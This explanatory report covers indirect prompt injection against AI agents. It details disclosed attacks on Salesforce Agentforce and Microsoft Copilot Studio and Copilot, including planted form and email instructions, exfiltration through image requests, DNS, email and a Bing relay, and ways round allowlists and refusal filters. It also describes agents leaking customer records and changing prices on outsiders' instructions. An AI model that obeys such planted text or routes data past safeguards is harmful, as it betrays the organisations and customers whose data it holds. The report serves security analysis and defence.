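# Bypassing patched prompt-injection defences through alternative input channels in AI agents

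## How outside text becomes an instruction to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as searching files or sending email, to carry out a task. Organisations can build their own agents on platforms such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Salesforce's Agentforce, which connect a model to company data and a set of actions. Much of what these agents read comes from outsiders, in enquiry forms, emails, shared documents and web pages. Prompt injection means planting text in this material so that the model treats it as an instruction. The agent then follows the attacker's instruction, using the access its owner gave it.

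The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Vendors fix the cases that researchers report to them by changing a filter, the model, the surrounding software, permissions or defaults. But because of how an agent handles text, a fix often leaves room for a variant, an attack with the same goal that arrives through another input, uses other words or sends the data out another way.

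### The agent loop

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by its ability to take in material from its environment, keep state from one turn to the next, plan, and change its environment through tools or messages to other agents. In practice, an agent works in a loop, illustrated below with an invented company.

The company sells office furniture. Its website has an enquiry form with a box for comments. The company's sales agent has two tools, one that looks up customer records and one that sends email. The developer has written instructions for it to read each enquiry, check for past orders and reply.

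1. The platform's software fills the context window, the single body of text that the model reads before it answers. In go the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the new enquiry, comment included.
2. The model produces output. This can be text for a person, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it.
3. The software carries out the call. The model never touches the customer database or the mail server itself.
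4. The software adds the tool's result to the context window and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

Suppose a visitor uses the comments box to ask about the price of desks, and also asks for the reply to be copied to a colleague at a second address. The request is reasonable, and a human clerk would probably agree to it. If the agent does too, it puts the second address into its email call because a visitor told it to, not anyone at the company. A request for another customer's order history would reach the model in the same place and the same form, with the lookup and email tools both ready for use. Security researchers have done much the same to real products through public forms.

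An AI agent can mistake outside text for an instruction even when no one intends an attack. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client on a small Microsoft model, told the model never to act on requests in emails, and asked it only to summarise some messages. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent one.

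### One sequence and no enforced boundary

Before each run, software converts everything the model will read into a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text turned into numbers. OpenAI's documentation for its harmony format describes a library that does this for messages and tool calls. Labels in the sequence mark which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool. But the labels are also tokens, and the model attends to every token "with the same architectural privilege", according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

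Telephone networks and databases once had this problem and solved it by separating commands from data. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how telephone lines once carried both voices and control signals, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. In databases, programmers can use a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance so that the engine treats whatever the visitor types purely as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix to work for prompt injection. He argues that a language model does not treat commands and values separately, because it only predicts the next token from the text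 so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

Model developers have instead trained models to follow an order of priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, states the rule formally for four sources, ranked from highest authority to lowest as system, developer, user and tool. The rule starts with the set $R$ of all possible responses and goes through the sources in that order. At each source, $S$ is the set of responses that satisfy its instructions. If $R$ and $S$ overlap, $R$ shrinks to $R \cap S$; otherwise, $R$ stays the same.

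Each source may narrow the choice further, and the rule discards any instruction that conflicts with every option still allowed. Because the rule only settles conflicts, a planted sentence that contradicts no instruction above it still counts as an instruction, at least on a literal reading. This is the case for the furniture company, whose developer never thought to forbid a second address.

Nothing forces the model to apply the rule, either. Guo and colleagues retrained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on examples of such conflicts. The share of attempts it withstood from human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, and it also did better against kinds of attack absent from its training. But it still failed against nearly 12% of the testers' attempts, whereas parameterised queries have no comparable failure rate.

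Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical text wrapped in different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. When the team relabelled ordinary user messages as tool output, the probes still registered them as user text at 76 to 88%, showing that the text's style outweighed its label. This confusion also made attacks more likely to succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the success rate was 2% where the planted command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. The study probed four open models of modest size, and whether the largest commercial models work the same way is an open question.

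Zverev and colleagues offer a way to define what is missing. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short extra instruction $x$, the probe string. Run the model $g$ once with $x$ among the instructions and once with $x$ among the data, and measure how far the two outputs differ:

$$\operatorname{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\, \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a measure of dissimilarity, and the average is over many such triples drawn from a distribution $p$. In one test item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph that ends with a request to name a group of crows. A model that separates instructions from data well reports the sentiment. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has carried out the request in the data. A model that joined its two inputs would score zero, because moving $x$ across the join would change nothing.

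Some researchers want to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes encoding the two differently from the first layer onward, by rotating the numerical representation of every data token. This is a research proposal, and an organisation that builds an agent on a commercial platform uses the model as supplied.

### Direct and indirect injection

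In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Microsoft also calls the indirect kind a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. The furniture company's problem is indirect because the visitor can access only a form, not the agent.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They noted that people had previously assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant and other systems, and classified them by how the text reaches the model. An attacker can put the text on a page that a search later retrieves, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The attacker can also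 hide it in an image or use a small instruction to fetch a longer one. Besides data theft, the harms they listed included fraud, malware, false summaries, loss of service, and text that spreads between mailboxes like a worm.

Writers use these terms differently. Vanessa Ho's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, written for Microsoft, calls the direct attack a jailbreak and treats both direct and indirect attacks as forms of prompt attack. Willison uses "jailbreaking" for tricking a model into embarrassing output and reserves "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He separates them because developers who think prompt injection means coaxing a chatbot into offensive remarks tend to conclude that it is the model vendor's problem and ignore it.

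### Ways in

An input channel is any route by which text reaches the model. What matters for security is who can write to it.

| Input channel | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Form field | Anyone who can open the form; for a public form, anyone on the internet |
| Email | Anyone who has the address or guesses it |
| Document | Its author, everyone with editing rights, and anyone who can share a file with the user |
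| Link parameter (text inside a web address that an assistant loads as a prompt) | Whoever composes the link and gets the user to open it |
| Web page | The site's operator, contributors such as job advertisers, and commenters |
| Tool result | Whoever supplies the data behind the tool |
| Stored memory | The agent, using text it read earlier, and so at one remove anyone in the rows above |

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) confirmed 12,075 planted instructions in web pages from a large public archive and traced who had introduced each one. Site operators accounted for 80.6%, third parties with content on the site for 17.6% and users' comments for 1.8%. The team found candidates by searching for known phrasings, so the count would have missed unusual wording. An agent that trusted only reputable sites' own text would still be relying on the kind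 of text where most of these instructions were found.

Outside text can reach an agent through a tool's description as well as its results. The tool's provider writes the description, and the model reads it to learn what the tool does. In April 2025, Microsoft warned developers that users do not see instructions in these descriptions, and that on a remotely hosted service the provider can change a description after the user has approved the tool (Microsoft, 2025). TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) reported on further guidance that Microsoft issued on the subject on 30 June 2026.

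An agent's long-term memory can delay the effect of injected text. Chu describes a document that enters memory during a routine search and influences an unrelated session weeks later, when nobody connects the agent's behaviour to the document.

### Ways out

To steal data, an attacker also needs an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which data can leave the agent's environment. The agent, or software acting on its output, writes to this channel, and the attacker only needs to be able to read what arrives.

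| Exfiltration channel | What carries the data | What the victim has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The agent's own email tool | Nothing, unless the platform asks for approval |
| Image request | The user's browser, as it fetches a picture from an address in the model's answer | View the answer |
| Link | The user's browser | Click |
| Generated file | A file that the agent saves where outsiders can read it, such as a public code repository | Nothing |
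| Running code | A program that the agent runs and that contacts an outside server | Nothing |

An attack is called zero-click if it needs no click or approval beyond ordinary use of the agent. Leaking data through an image request qualifies, because browsers load images automatically. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) adds another channel. If an outsider can observe whether the agent used a certain tool, the agent's choice to use it or not reveals one bit of information. This channel is slow, but it means that any action with a visible effect could leak data.

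### Willison's three conditions

Willison attributes the danger of data theft to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally, which he calls the lethal trifecta. The sales agent meets all three conditions because it has the customer records, the comment box and the email tool. Removing any one of the three conditions would prevent this particular theft, because the agent would have no customer records to reveal, no way to receive a stranger's instructions, or no way to send the data out by email or another route.

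The test is useful because it can be applied to a list of tools before anyone has written an attack. It also shows why agent-building platforms are hard for vendors to secure, since each connector can be harmless alone and the customer chooses how to combine them. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources in this way. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public reports that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish changes.

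### Five kinds of fix

Vendors' repairs fall into five kinds, according to what each one changes. It helps to judge them using Microsoft's distinction between probabilistic defences, which lower the chance that an attack works, and deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

Filtering by wording controls which text reaches the model. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden phrases. A better one is an injection classifier, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which is a second model that flags likely attacks so the application can block them. Both are probabilistic, so some attacks can get through. David C advises caution about blocking phrases because an attack can be reworded in infinitely many ways. Willison criticises vendors who advertise a 95% catch rate, which he considers a failing grade in web security. At the furniture company,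 a filter might block the reported comment but let through a more polite one.

Retraining or replacing a model changes how it responds to outside text without changing the text itself, as with GPT-5-Mini's retraining. Developers can also influence the model's response without retraining. Microsoft's Spotlighting, for instance, marks outside text throughout and tells the model not to obey marked text. Like retraining, this makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions but doesn't rule it out. Ye and colleagues argue that today's models resist mostly by recognising familiar attacks, which would mean that each round of training protects only against wording already used. The gains that Guo and colleagues measured on unfamiliar attacks suggest that this view is too pessimistic, though they are far from a guarantee.

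Closing an exfiltration channel removes one way for data to leave, though the model may still go wrong. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an assistant's answers could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that technique deterministically, and it says it routinely looks for variants of reported issues. Willison lists fourteen affected products between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT and Slack, and observes that vendors usually responded by closing the exfiltration channel. This reliably prevents leaks through the closed channel but doesn't protect the others.

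Reducing an agent's permissions limits what it can read or do. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A visitor to the furniture site can't open other customers' records, so an agent reading that visitor's comment shouldn't be able to either. Software outside the model can enforce this limit however the comment is worded. The drawback is that an agent with less access to information can answer fewer questions.

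Requiring human confirmation gives the final decision to the user instead of the agent. Copilot in Outlook drafts a message, but the user has to approve and send it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. The software can guarantee that the user is asked for approval, but a busy salesperson on the fortieth reply of the day may still miss an extra address.

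### Counting the combinations

Suppose the furniture company extends its agent. The agent now reads the enquiry form, incoming email, shared documents, web pages and the results of a delivery-tracking tool. It can send email, display images and links in its answers, and save quotations as files in a folder that customers can open. Any of the five input channels can be combined with any of the four exfiltration channels, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 complete paths for stealing data.

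Suppose an agent has five input channels and four exfiltration channels, which makes 20 possible attack routes. A researcher reports one that enters through a form and leaves by email. If the vendor blocks only that route, 19 remain. If it closes an exfiltration channel, for example by refusing to load images from outside servers, 15 remain (5 × 3). If it closes an input channel, for example by no longer letting the agent read web pages, 16 remain (4 × 4). Closing an exfiltration channel removes more routes here only because the agent has more input channels than exfiltration channels; the result would reverse if it had fewer. Theft becomes impossible only when the vendor closes every input channel or every exfiltration channel, and the company wanted an agent mostly for what it can do with the input channels.

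The count treats all combinations as equally open, which they seldom are, and doesn't measure how likely each route is. It also leaves out wording. A classifier trained on the reported comment may not close even the one path from form to email, because a rephrased comment can still get through. Permissions leave all 20 paths in place but limit the data that can be sent through them. If the agent can read only the enquirer's own record, it has hardly anything to send.

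An attack can do damage without sending any data out. A planted comment might lead the agent to change a delivery address in a customer's record or insert a false price in a shared document. The attacker needs only an input channel and a tool that writes. If the agent can change one store of records, each of the five input channels adds a path, which brings the total to 25. Those five paths would remain even if the vendor closed all four exfiltration channels.

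## Disclosed cases: public forms and emails on agent-building platforms

Security firms have published demonstrations of attacks on agents much like the fictional furniture company's sales agent, built on Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. In five of the six cases below, a stranger could plant text through a form or an email. In the sixth, the travel-booking case, the attacker typed to the agent directly.

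| Published | Case | Platform | Input channel | Exfiltration channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Email-triggered customer service agent | Copilot Studio | Email | Email |
| September 2025 | ForcedLeak | Agentforce | Public lead form | Image request |
| December 2025 | Travel-booking agent | Copilot Studio | Chat with the agent | The agent's answer |
| April 2026 | ShareLeak | Copilot Studio | SharePoint form | Email |
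| April 2026 | PipeLeak | Agentforce | Public lead form | Email |
| September 2026 | SalesBleed | Agentforce | Public lead form | Lookup of an internet address |

### Agentforce: one public form, three exits

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and deals. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and files each submission as a lead, a possible customer for the sales staff to follow up. Anyone can fill in the form, and researchers have used it three times to make an Agentforce agent leak data.

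Noma Security found the first path, ForcedLeak, and disclosed it in September 2025. Noma put its instructions in the form's Description field, which holds around 42,000 characters according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent to process the new lead. The agent then followed them along with the employee's request. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) lists customer contact details and sales pipeline data among the information the agent could access.

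The data left through an image request. Salesforce had tried to prevent this with a Content Security Policy, a list of the outside addresses that a user's browser may contact. But one domain on the list had expired, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Noma registered the domain. According to the firm's own account, reproduced by Salesforce Ben, it set up a server to log incoming requests and pick out the data they carried.

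Noma notified Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had deployed patches by 8 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the company re-secured the expired domain and began enforcing its list of Trusted URLs, which stopped agents from sending output to web addresses outside the list. Both changes restricted where data could go, but a stranger's text could still reach the agent through the form, and the agent could still mistake it for an instruction. Noma also advised customers to search their lead data for suspicious instructions, which is sensible because a lead planted before the patch stays in the database.

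In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak, an attack that again used a public lead form. When an employee asks the agent to review the lead, the agent follows text planted in the form, looks up lead records and emails them to the attacker. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that one submission was enough to extract many leads in bulk in Capsule's demonstration. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Capsule encountered no limit on the volume, and quotes its chief executive, Naor Paz, as saying, "The agent would just continue to leak all the CRM." It adds that the employee saw no sign of data leaving.

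PipeLeak didn't have to defeat the ForcedLeak fix, because the Trusted URLs list governs web addresses in an agent's output, while an email goes out through a tool the customer has authorised the agent to use. Of the 20 paths in the furniture company example, Salesforce had dealt with those that end in an image or a link, and Capsule used the one from form to email.

The third case did defeat that fix. The security firm Zenity published SalesBleed, which again used instructions planted through Web-to-Lead, on 24 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that the attack evaded the Trusted URLs control by making the agent leak company names and deal sizes through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. Zenity told Salesforce in June, and Salesforce finished repairing the control on 18 August.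 The repair again addressed how data leaves the agent. Zenity warned that the same risk exists in other agents that combine three conditions much like Willison's.

A company that collects leads through a public form has to let strangers write in it, so it is understandable that Salesforce worked on blocking the routes by which data could leave. It could also have reduced the agent's permissions, because in all three cases an agent handling one stranger's lead could read records unrelated to it. No such restriction appears in the published accounts of the fixes.

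### The dispute over configuration

Salesforce fixed its own software after ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, but it first responded to PipeLeak by pointing to its customers' settings. CSO Online reports that Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the way the data leaked "configuration-specific", because customers could turn on an optional control that requires an employee to confirm the agent's actions. With that control on, an employee would have seen the email before it was sent.

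Capsule rejected this. "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent," Paz told VentureBeat. Capsule also argued that the defaults were insecure, since a system built for automation shouldn't let untrusted text change an agent's goals.

Salesforce then changed its position. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that after the article came out, a spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for agents' email actions.

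Salesforce had a point about configuration, because PipeLeak worked only if an agent could email outsiders without human approval, and customers could have built agents that required it. But Salesforce chose the default, and an employee who builds an agent without security training has little reason to look for the setting. Changing the default was therefore a real improvement, whoever was to blame for the original flaw. The change also answers much of Paz's objection, which was to requiring approval for every operation. An agent that needs approval only to send email can still look up records and draft replies by itself.

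Salesforce gave no details of what it had changed, and a remedy for "the specific scenario" may not cover a reworded comment or another way of getting data out. A customer can presumably switch a default off again, and a confirmation step for email does not block the web-address route that Zenity reported two months later.

AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a similar finding about ServiceNow, which sells software for handling support requests and other office work. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, planted an instruction in a support ticket. The agent that read the ticket passed the task to other agents, including one that could read customer records and one that could send email. ServiceNow replied that the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on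 by default. Costello wanted it off until a customer enabled it. He conceded that the only real fix would be a human check, which would undercut the automation.

The two companies faced much the same choice, and the difference in their responses matters most to customers who never read security notices. These customers now get the confirmation step automatically on Agentforce but are still exposed to the attack on ServiceNow.

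### Copilot Studio: an inbox open to anyone

Microsoft's Copilot Studio had a comparable problem earlier, with email as the input. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a replica of a customer service agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. The researchers chose this agent because Microsoft had presented the original on its YouTube channel as a flagship example of Copilot Studio's capabilities.

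The agent ran whenever an email arrived in its inbox, whoever had sent it. It could read a file listing which employee handled each customer account. It also had tools for looking up customer data to fill in missing details before forwarding a request to the right person. In the replica, Zenity connected these tools to a Salesforce CRM.

The researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its data sources and tools, then used those names in further emails to ask for the contents. The agent replied with the whole account file, which had about ten rows in the replica. Zenity estimates that the agent could have leaked about 100 rows at a time. In response to another email, the agent sent dozens of complete CRM records, as many as would fit in one message.

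In Zenity's attack, the attacker's own email set the agent running, and no employee took part at any point. ForcedLeak and PipeLeak worked only once someone asked the agent about the planted lead. Email also let Zenity's researchers ask the agent what tools it had and read its reply, whereas a visitor who fills in a lead form normally sees nothing of what the agent does next and has to guess.

Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. Zenity tested the attack the next day and found that it no longer worked. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000.

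Microsoft didn't explain what it had changed. Zenity inferred from its tests that the fix was mainly an injection classifier, which now caught the planted text before it reached the agent. That is a reasonable guess, but an outside tester would see much the same result if Microsoft had stopped the attack with some other change.

If Zenity guessed right, attackers could still use any wording that the classifier failed to recognise. Zenity distrusts such filters for the same reason as David C, and says outright that prompt injection is still possible. But its article doesn't demonstrate a new message that gets past this fix.

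Zenity's main advice to customers is to list the exact email addresses that may trigger an agent, so that a stranger's email never starts it. This defence doesn't depend on a classifier, and it would suit an agent that serves a company's own staff or a few known suppliers. But a customer service inbox has to accept mail from people the company doesn't yet know, so the McKinsey agent could hardly have done its job with such a list. For an agent like that, the safer options are to limit what it can look up and where it can send email.

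### ShareLeak and the January patch

On 24 November 2025, seven months after Microsoft's fix for the Zenity case, Capsule found another way into Copilot Studio agents. The attack started with a form built in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists within an organisation. An organisation could make the form public, which let anyone write in its comment field, and could set an agent to start work on each submission.

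According to VentureBeat, Capsule found that Copilot Studio placed the comment alongside the agent's own instructions without sanitizing it. Capsule's comment imitated a system message, and the agent accepted it as one. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding, from their probes, that a model can rely more on a text's style than on its source.

The agent then searched the SharePoint Lists connected to it and found customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. It emailed them to Capsule through Outlook.

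Two of Microsoft's controls could have prevented this. One safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the data was sent anyway. The other, data loss prevention software, is meant to stop sensitive information from leaving an organisation. It didn't block the email because the agent used a legitimate Outlook action and the system treated the email as authorised. This suggests that better detection alone wouldn't have helped, because the warning also needed to stop the email.

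Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on its own servers on 15 January 2026, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw is listed in CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities, and scores 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The register's entry, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classes it as a type of command injection that needs no login and no action by a victim. The entry doesn't mention the form or what Microsoft changed. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) links the entry to Capsule through its acknowledgments and lists an official fix.

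Outsiders therefore can't tell what kind of fix this was, or which attacks it didn't block. Microsoft might have separated form text from the agent's instructions, which would help against many wordings. It might have made the existing safety mechanism block what it had previously only flagged, or trained a classifier on Capsule's comment. Each of these would stop the reported attack but leave a different set of variants unblocked.

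Customers can still limit the damage without knowing which it was. VentureBeat recommends letting agents email only addresses inside the organisation, and making an inventory of the SharePoint Lists that each agent can read. It also advises checking for signs of theft between 24 November and 15 January. The end date makes sense, but 24 November is only when Capsule found the flaw. Someone else could have used it earlier, so a careful review would go back to when the organisation first connected an agent to a public form.

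Claw Times wrote that Microsoft's patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration", but it describes no test carried out after 15 January. Its evidence is VentureBeat's report that a safety mechanism flagged the request and the data left anyway, which VentureBeat says happened "during Capsule's testing". CSO Online also places the flagged leak before the patch, which Microsoft issued after the flaw was disclosed to it. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* treats the flaw as fixed.

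The confusion probably comes from VentureBeat's headline, which mentions the patch before the leak. In the article, "anyway" means despite the safety mechanism's warning. The published evidence therefore supports only the claim that ShareLeak got past a control that existed before the patch. Nobody has shown publicly that Capsule's attack still worked after the patch, or that the patch would stop a variant.

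### A test through the chat window

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) resembles these cases in that it also involves Copilot Studio, SharePoint and leaked customer records, but here the attacker chatted with the agent directly. Tenable, a security company, built an AI travel agent for customers, and its researchers then posed as a customer.

The agent could create, look up and edit bookings in a SharePoint file, which Tenable had filled with invented names and credit card details. It had instructions to behave restrictively, and it refused when the researchers asked what tools it had. When they rephrased the request in a form that resembled a known injection, it gave them the full list.

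Getting other people's data was even easier. Tenable had given the agent an action that fetched a single booking rather than one that fetched several, expecting this to limit each customer to one reservation. When the researchers asked for a range of reservation numbers, the agent repeated the action for each and returned all the credit card details in one message. The agent's permission to edit a booking also covered its price, so the researchers got it to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

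Any injection here was direct, and Tenable itself says that the request for several bookings involved no trick. The attacker needed no exfiltration channel beyond the chat, because the agent answered them directly. Someone who plants a comment in a SharePoint form never sees the agent's answer and has to find a tool that will send the data out. Blocking outbound email would therefore have stopped ShareLeak but made no difference in the travel agent case.

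Tenable's article doesn't describe a fix by Microsoft. It advises customers to split up sensitive data, restrict what each agent can read, and limit editing to the fields that users need to change. Those measures would work against both kinds of attacker. The test is good evidence that an agent's written instructions don't enforce permissions, but it doesn't show whether outsiders could attack an agent through forms or emails, so it shouldn't be counted as another case like ShareLeak.

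### What one case can prove

Each of these reports shows that, on a particular configuration at a particular time, text entered by one route and data left by another. In five of the six cases, the vendor corroborated the report by confirming the behaviour or changing its product. For the sixth, Tenable's test, the only source is Tenable's own account.

One working attack is enough to refute a claim that a product is safe from attacks of that kind, but it shows little about how often the attack would work. Zenity Labs shows the emails that succeeded but doesn't say how many others failed first, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Combining published successes wouldn't give a rate either, because researchers seldom report failed attempts.

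None of the cases shows how many organisations were exposed. Zenity attacked a replica of one agent, and Tenable designed its own. According to a figure attributed to Microsoft in Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026), more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools. Some of these agents probably met all three of Willison's conditions, but the figure doesn't show how many.

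Severity scores describe how bad an attack would be if someone carried it out. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that ForcedLeak's CVSS score was first 9.1 and was later raised to 9.4. Neither number estimates how many Salesforce customers lost data. ShareLeak's score of 7.5 reflects only the loss of confidential information, not damage from altered records.

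The researchers themselves caused the leaks described in the published accounts, but retellings sometimes blur whether criminals also used these paths. The title of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reads like a report of real thefts. For ShareLeak, the CVE entry includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation as of 24 January 2026. That was before Capsule published its findings, so the assessment can't cover what happened afterwards, and an absence of known attacks doesn't prove that there were none.

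Noma, Capsule, Zenity and Tenable, which found these flaws, all sell products for securing AI agents. Capsule announced $7 million in funding on the day it published ShareLeak and PipeLeak. Its product checks an agent's tool calls before they run, so Paz's argument against human approval is also an argument for buying it. Tenable's article ends with a link to its own product.

This gives the firms a reason to choose dramatic demonstrations and to describe existing protections as inadequate. But it gives Microsoft and Salesforce no reason to confirm flaws that weren't there, so the attack paths deserve more trust than the general claims built on them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports after seeing too many overhyped ones, but still calls the Zenity report "sobering reading"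 for anyone planning to introduce such agents.

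## Disclosed cases: fixes evaded through another input or a new wording

An attack that works after a vendor's fix is either a bypass or an uncovered sibling. A bypass gets through the part of the product that the vendor changed. An uncovered sibling exploits the same weakness somewhere the vendor did not change, such as another input or a related product. If the furniture company filters its enquiry form, for example, a reworded comment that gets past the filter is a bypass, and the original comment sent by unfiltered email is an uncovered sibling.

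After a bypass, the vendor needs a stronger fix in the same place, whereas after an uncovered sibling it may already have an adequate fix and need only find the other places with the same weakness and apply it there. A bypass is harder to prove, because a researcher has to show that the original attack stopped working and that a variant then worked against the same product. Of the cases below, only an attack on Copilot for Word clearly meets that standard.

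### Prompts carried in links

Many AI assistants can take a prompt from a link, which a website might use to open the assistant with a question already filled in. An attacker can write such a link too. Because it leads to the assistant's genuine site, even a careful employee has little reason to distrust it, and a filter for suspicious links is unlikely to block it.

Training a model to rank its sources of instructions gives little protection here, because the software passes the link's text to the model as the user's own message, with the same priority as anything the user typed. But the software can identify text that came from a link and hold it until the user presses Enter, however the attacker words the prompt. The user still has to read the text before approving it.

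Varonis, a company that sells data security software, found three attacks on Microsoft's assistants that used this input.

| Attack | Product | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot search, for organisations | Varonis gives no date | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
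| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | December 2025 | First protections in February 2026, full fix on 18 August | 18 August 2026 |

### Reprompt

In *Reprompt* (2026), Varonis showed that one click on a link could open Copilot in the victim's logged-in session and immediately run an attacker's prompt. The attacker could use the prompt to make Copilot collect personal details and then request a web page from the attacker's server with those details in the URL. The attacker could then read them in the server's log.

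Copilot had a safeguard against sending secrets in web addresses, but it covered only the first request. When Varonis tested it with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the address before first fetching the page, but left it in when it repeated the request. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check to save processing time.

The attacker's server could also answer each request with a new instruction. Copilot might first send the user's location, then a summary of the user's last conversation, and so on for as long as the attacker liked. Anyone who inspected the link would see only the first instruction. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the tab.

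Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Varonis doesn't describe what Microsoft changed. The fix may have stopped links from running prompts, extended the safeguard to repeated requests, or done both. Varonis advised vendors in general to treat text in links as untrusted and to keep safeguards active through follow-up requests.

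When Varonis published Reprompt, it wrote that the attack did not affect organisations using Microsoft 365 Copilot, and The Hacker News repeated this. An administrator who read either account in January would reasonably have concluded that they had nothing to check.

### SearchLeak and the relay through Bing

Five months later, Varonis showed that the same input worked in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search, which looks through an organisation's emails, meetings and files. The attack in *SearchLeak* (2026) had three stages.

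1. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. The link carried text meant as a search query, but Copilot also followed instructions in it. Copilot found an email in the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image, with the email's title in the image's address.
2. The victim's browser requested the image. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such markup into harmless plain text, but the safeguard acted only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the request had already left.
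3. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A Content Security Policy prevented the browser from loading images from an attacker's server, but it allowed images from Bing. Bing offers a search by image, for which it fetches a picture from an address supplied to it. Bing's server therefore contacted the attacker's server and delivered the stolen title as part of the address.

The attack could expose email titles, which often contain security codes and password-reset notices. The Next Web notes that such codes can remain valid for several minutes. The attack could also expose meeting details and any files the victim had permission to open.

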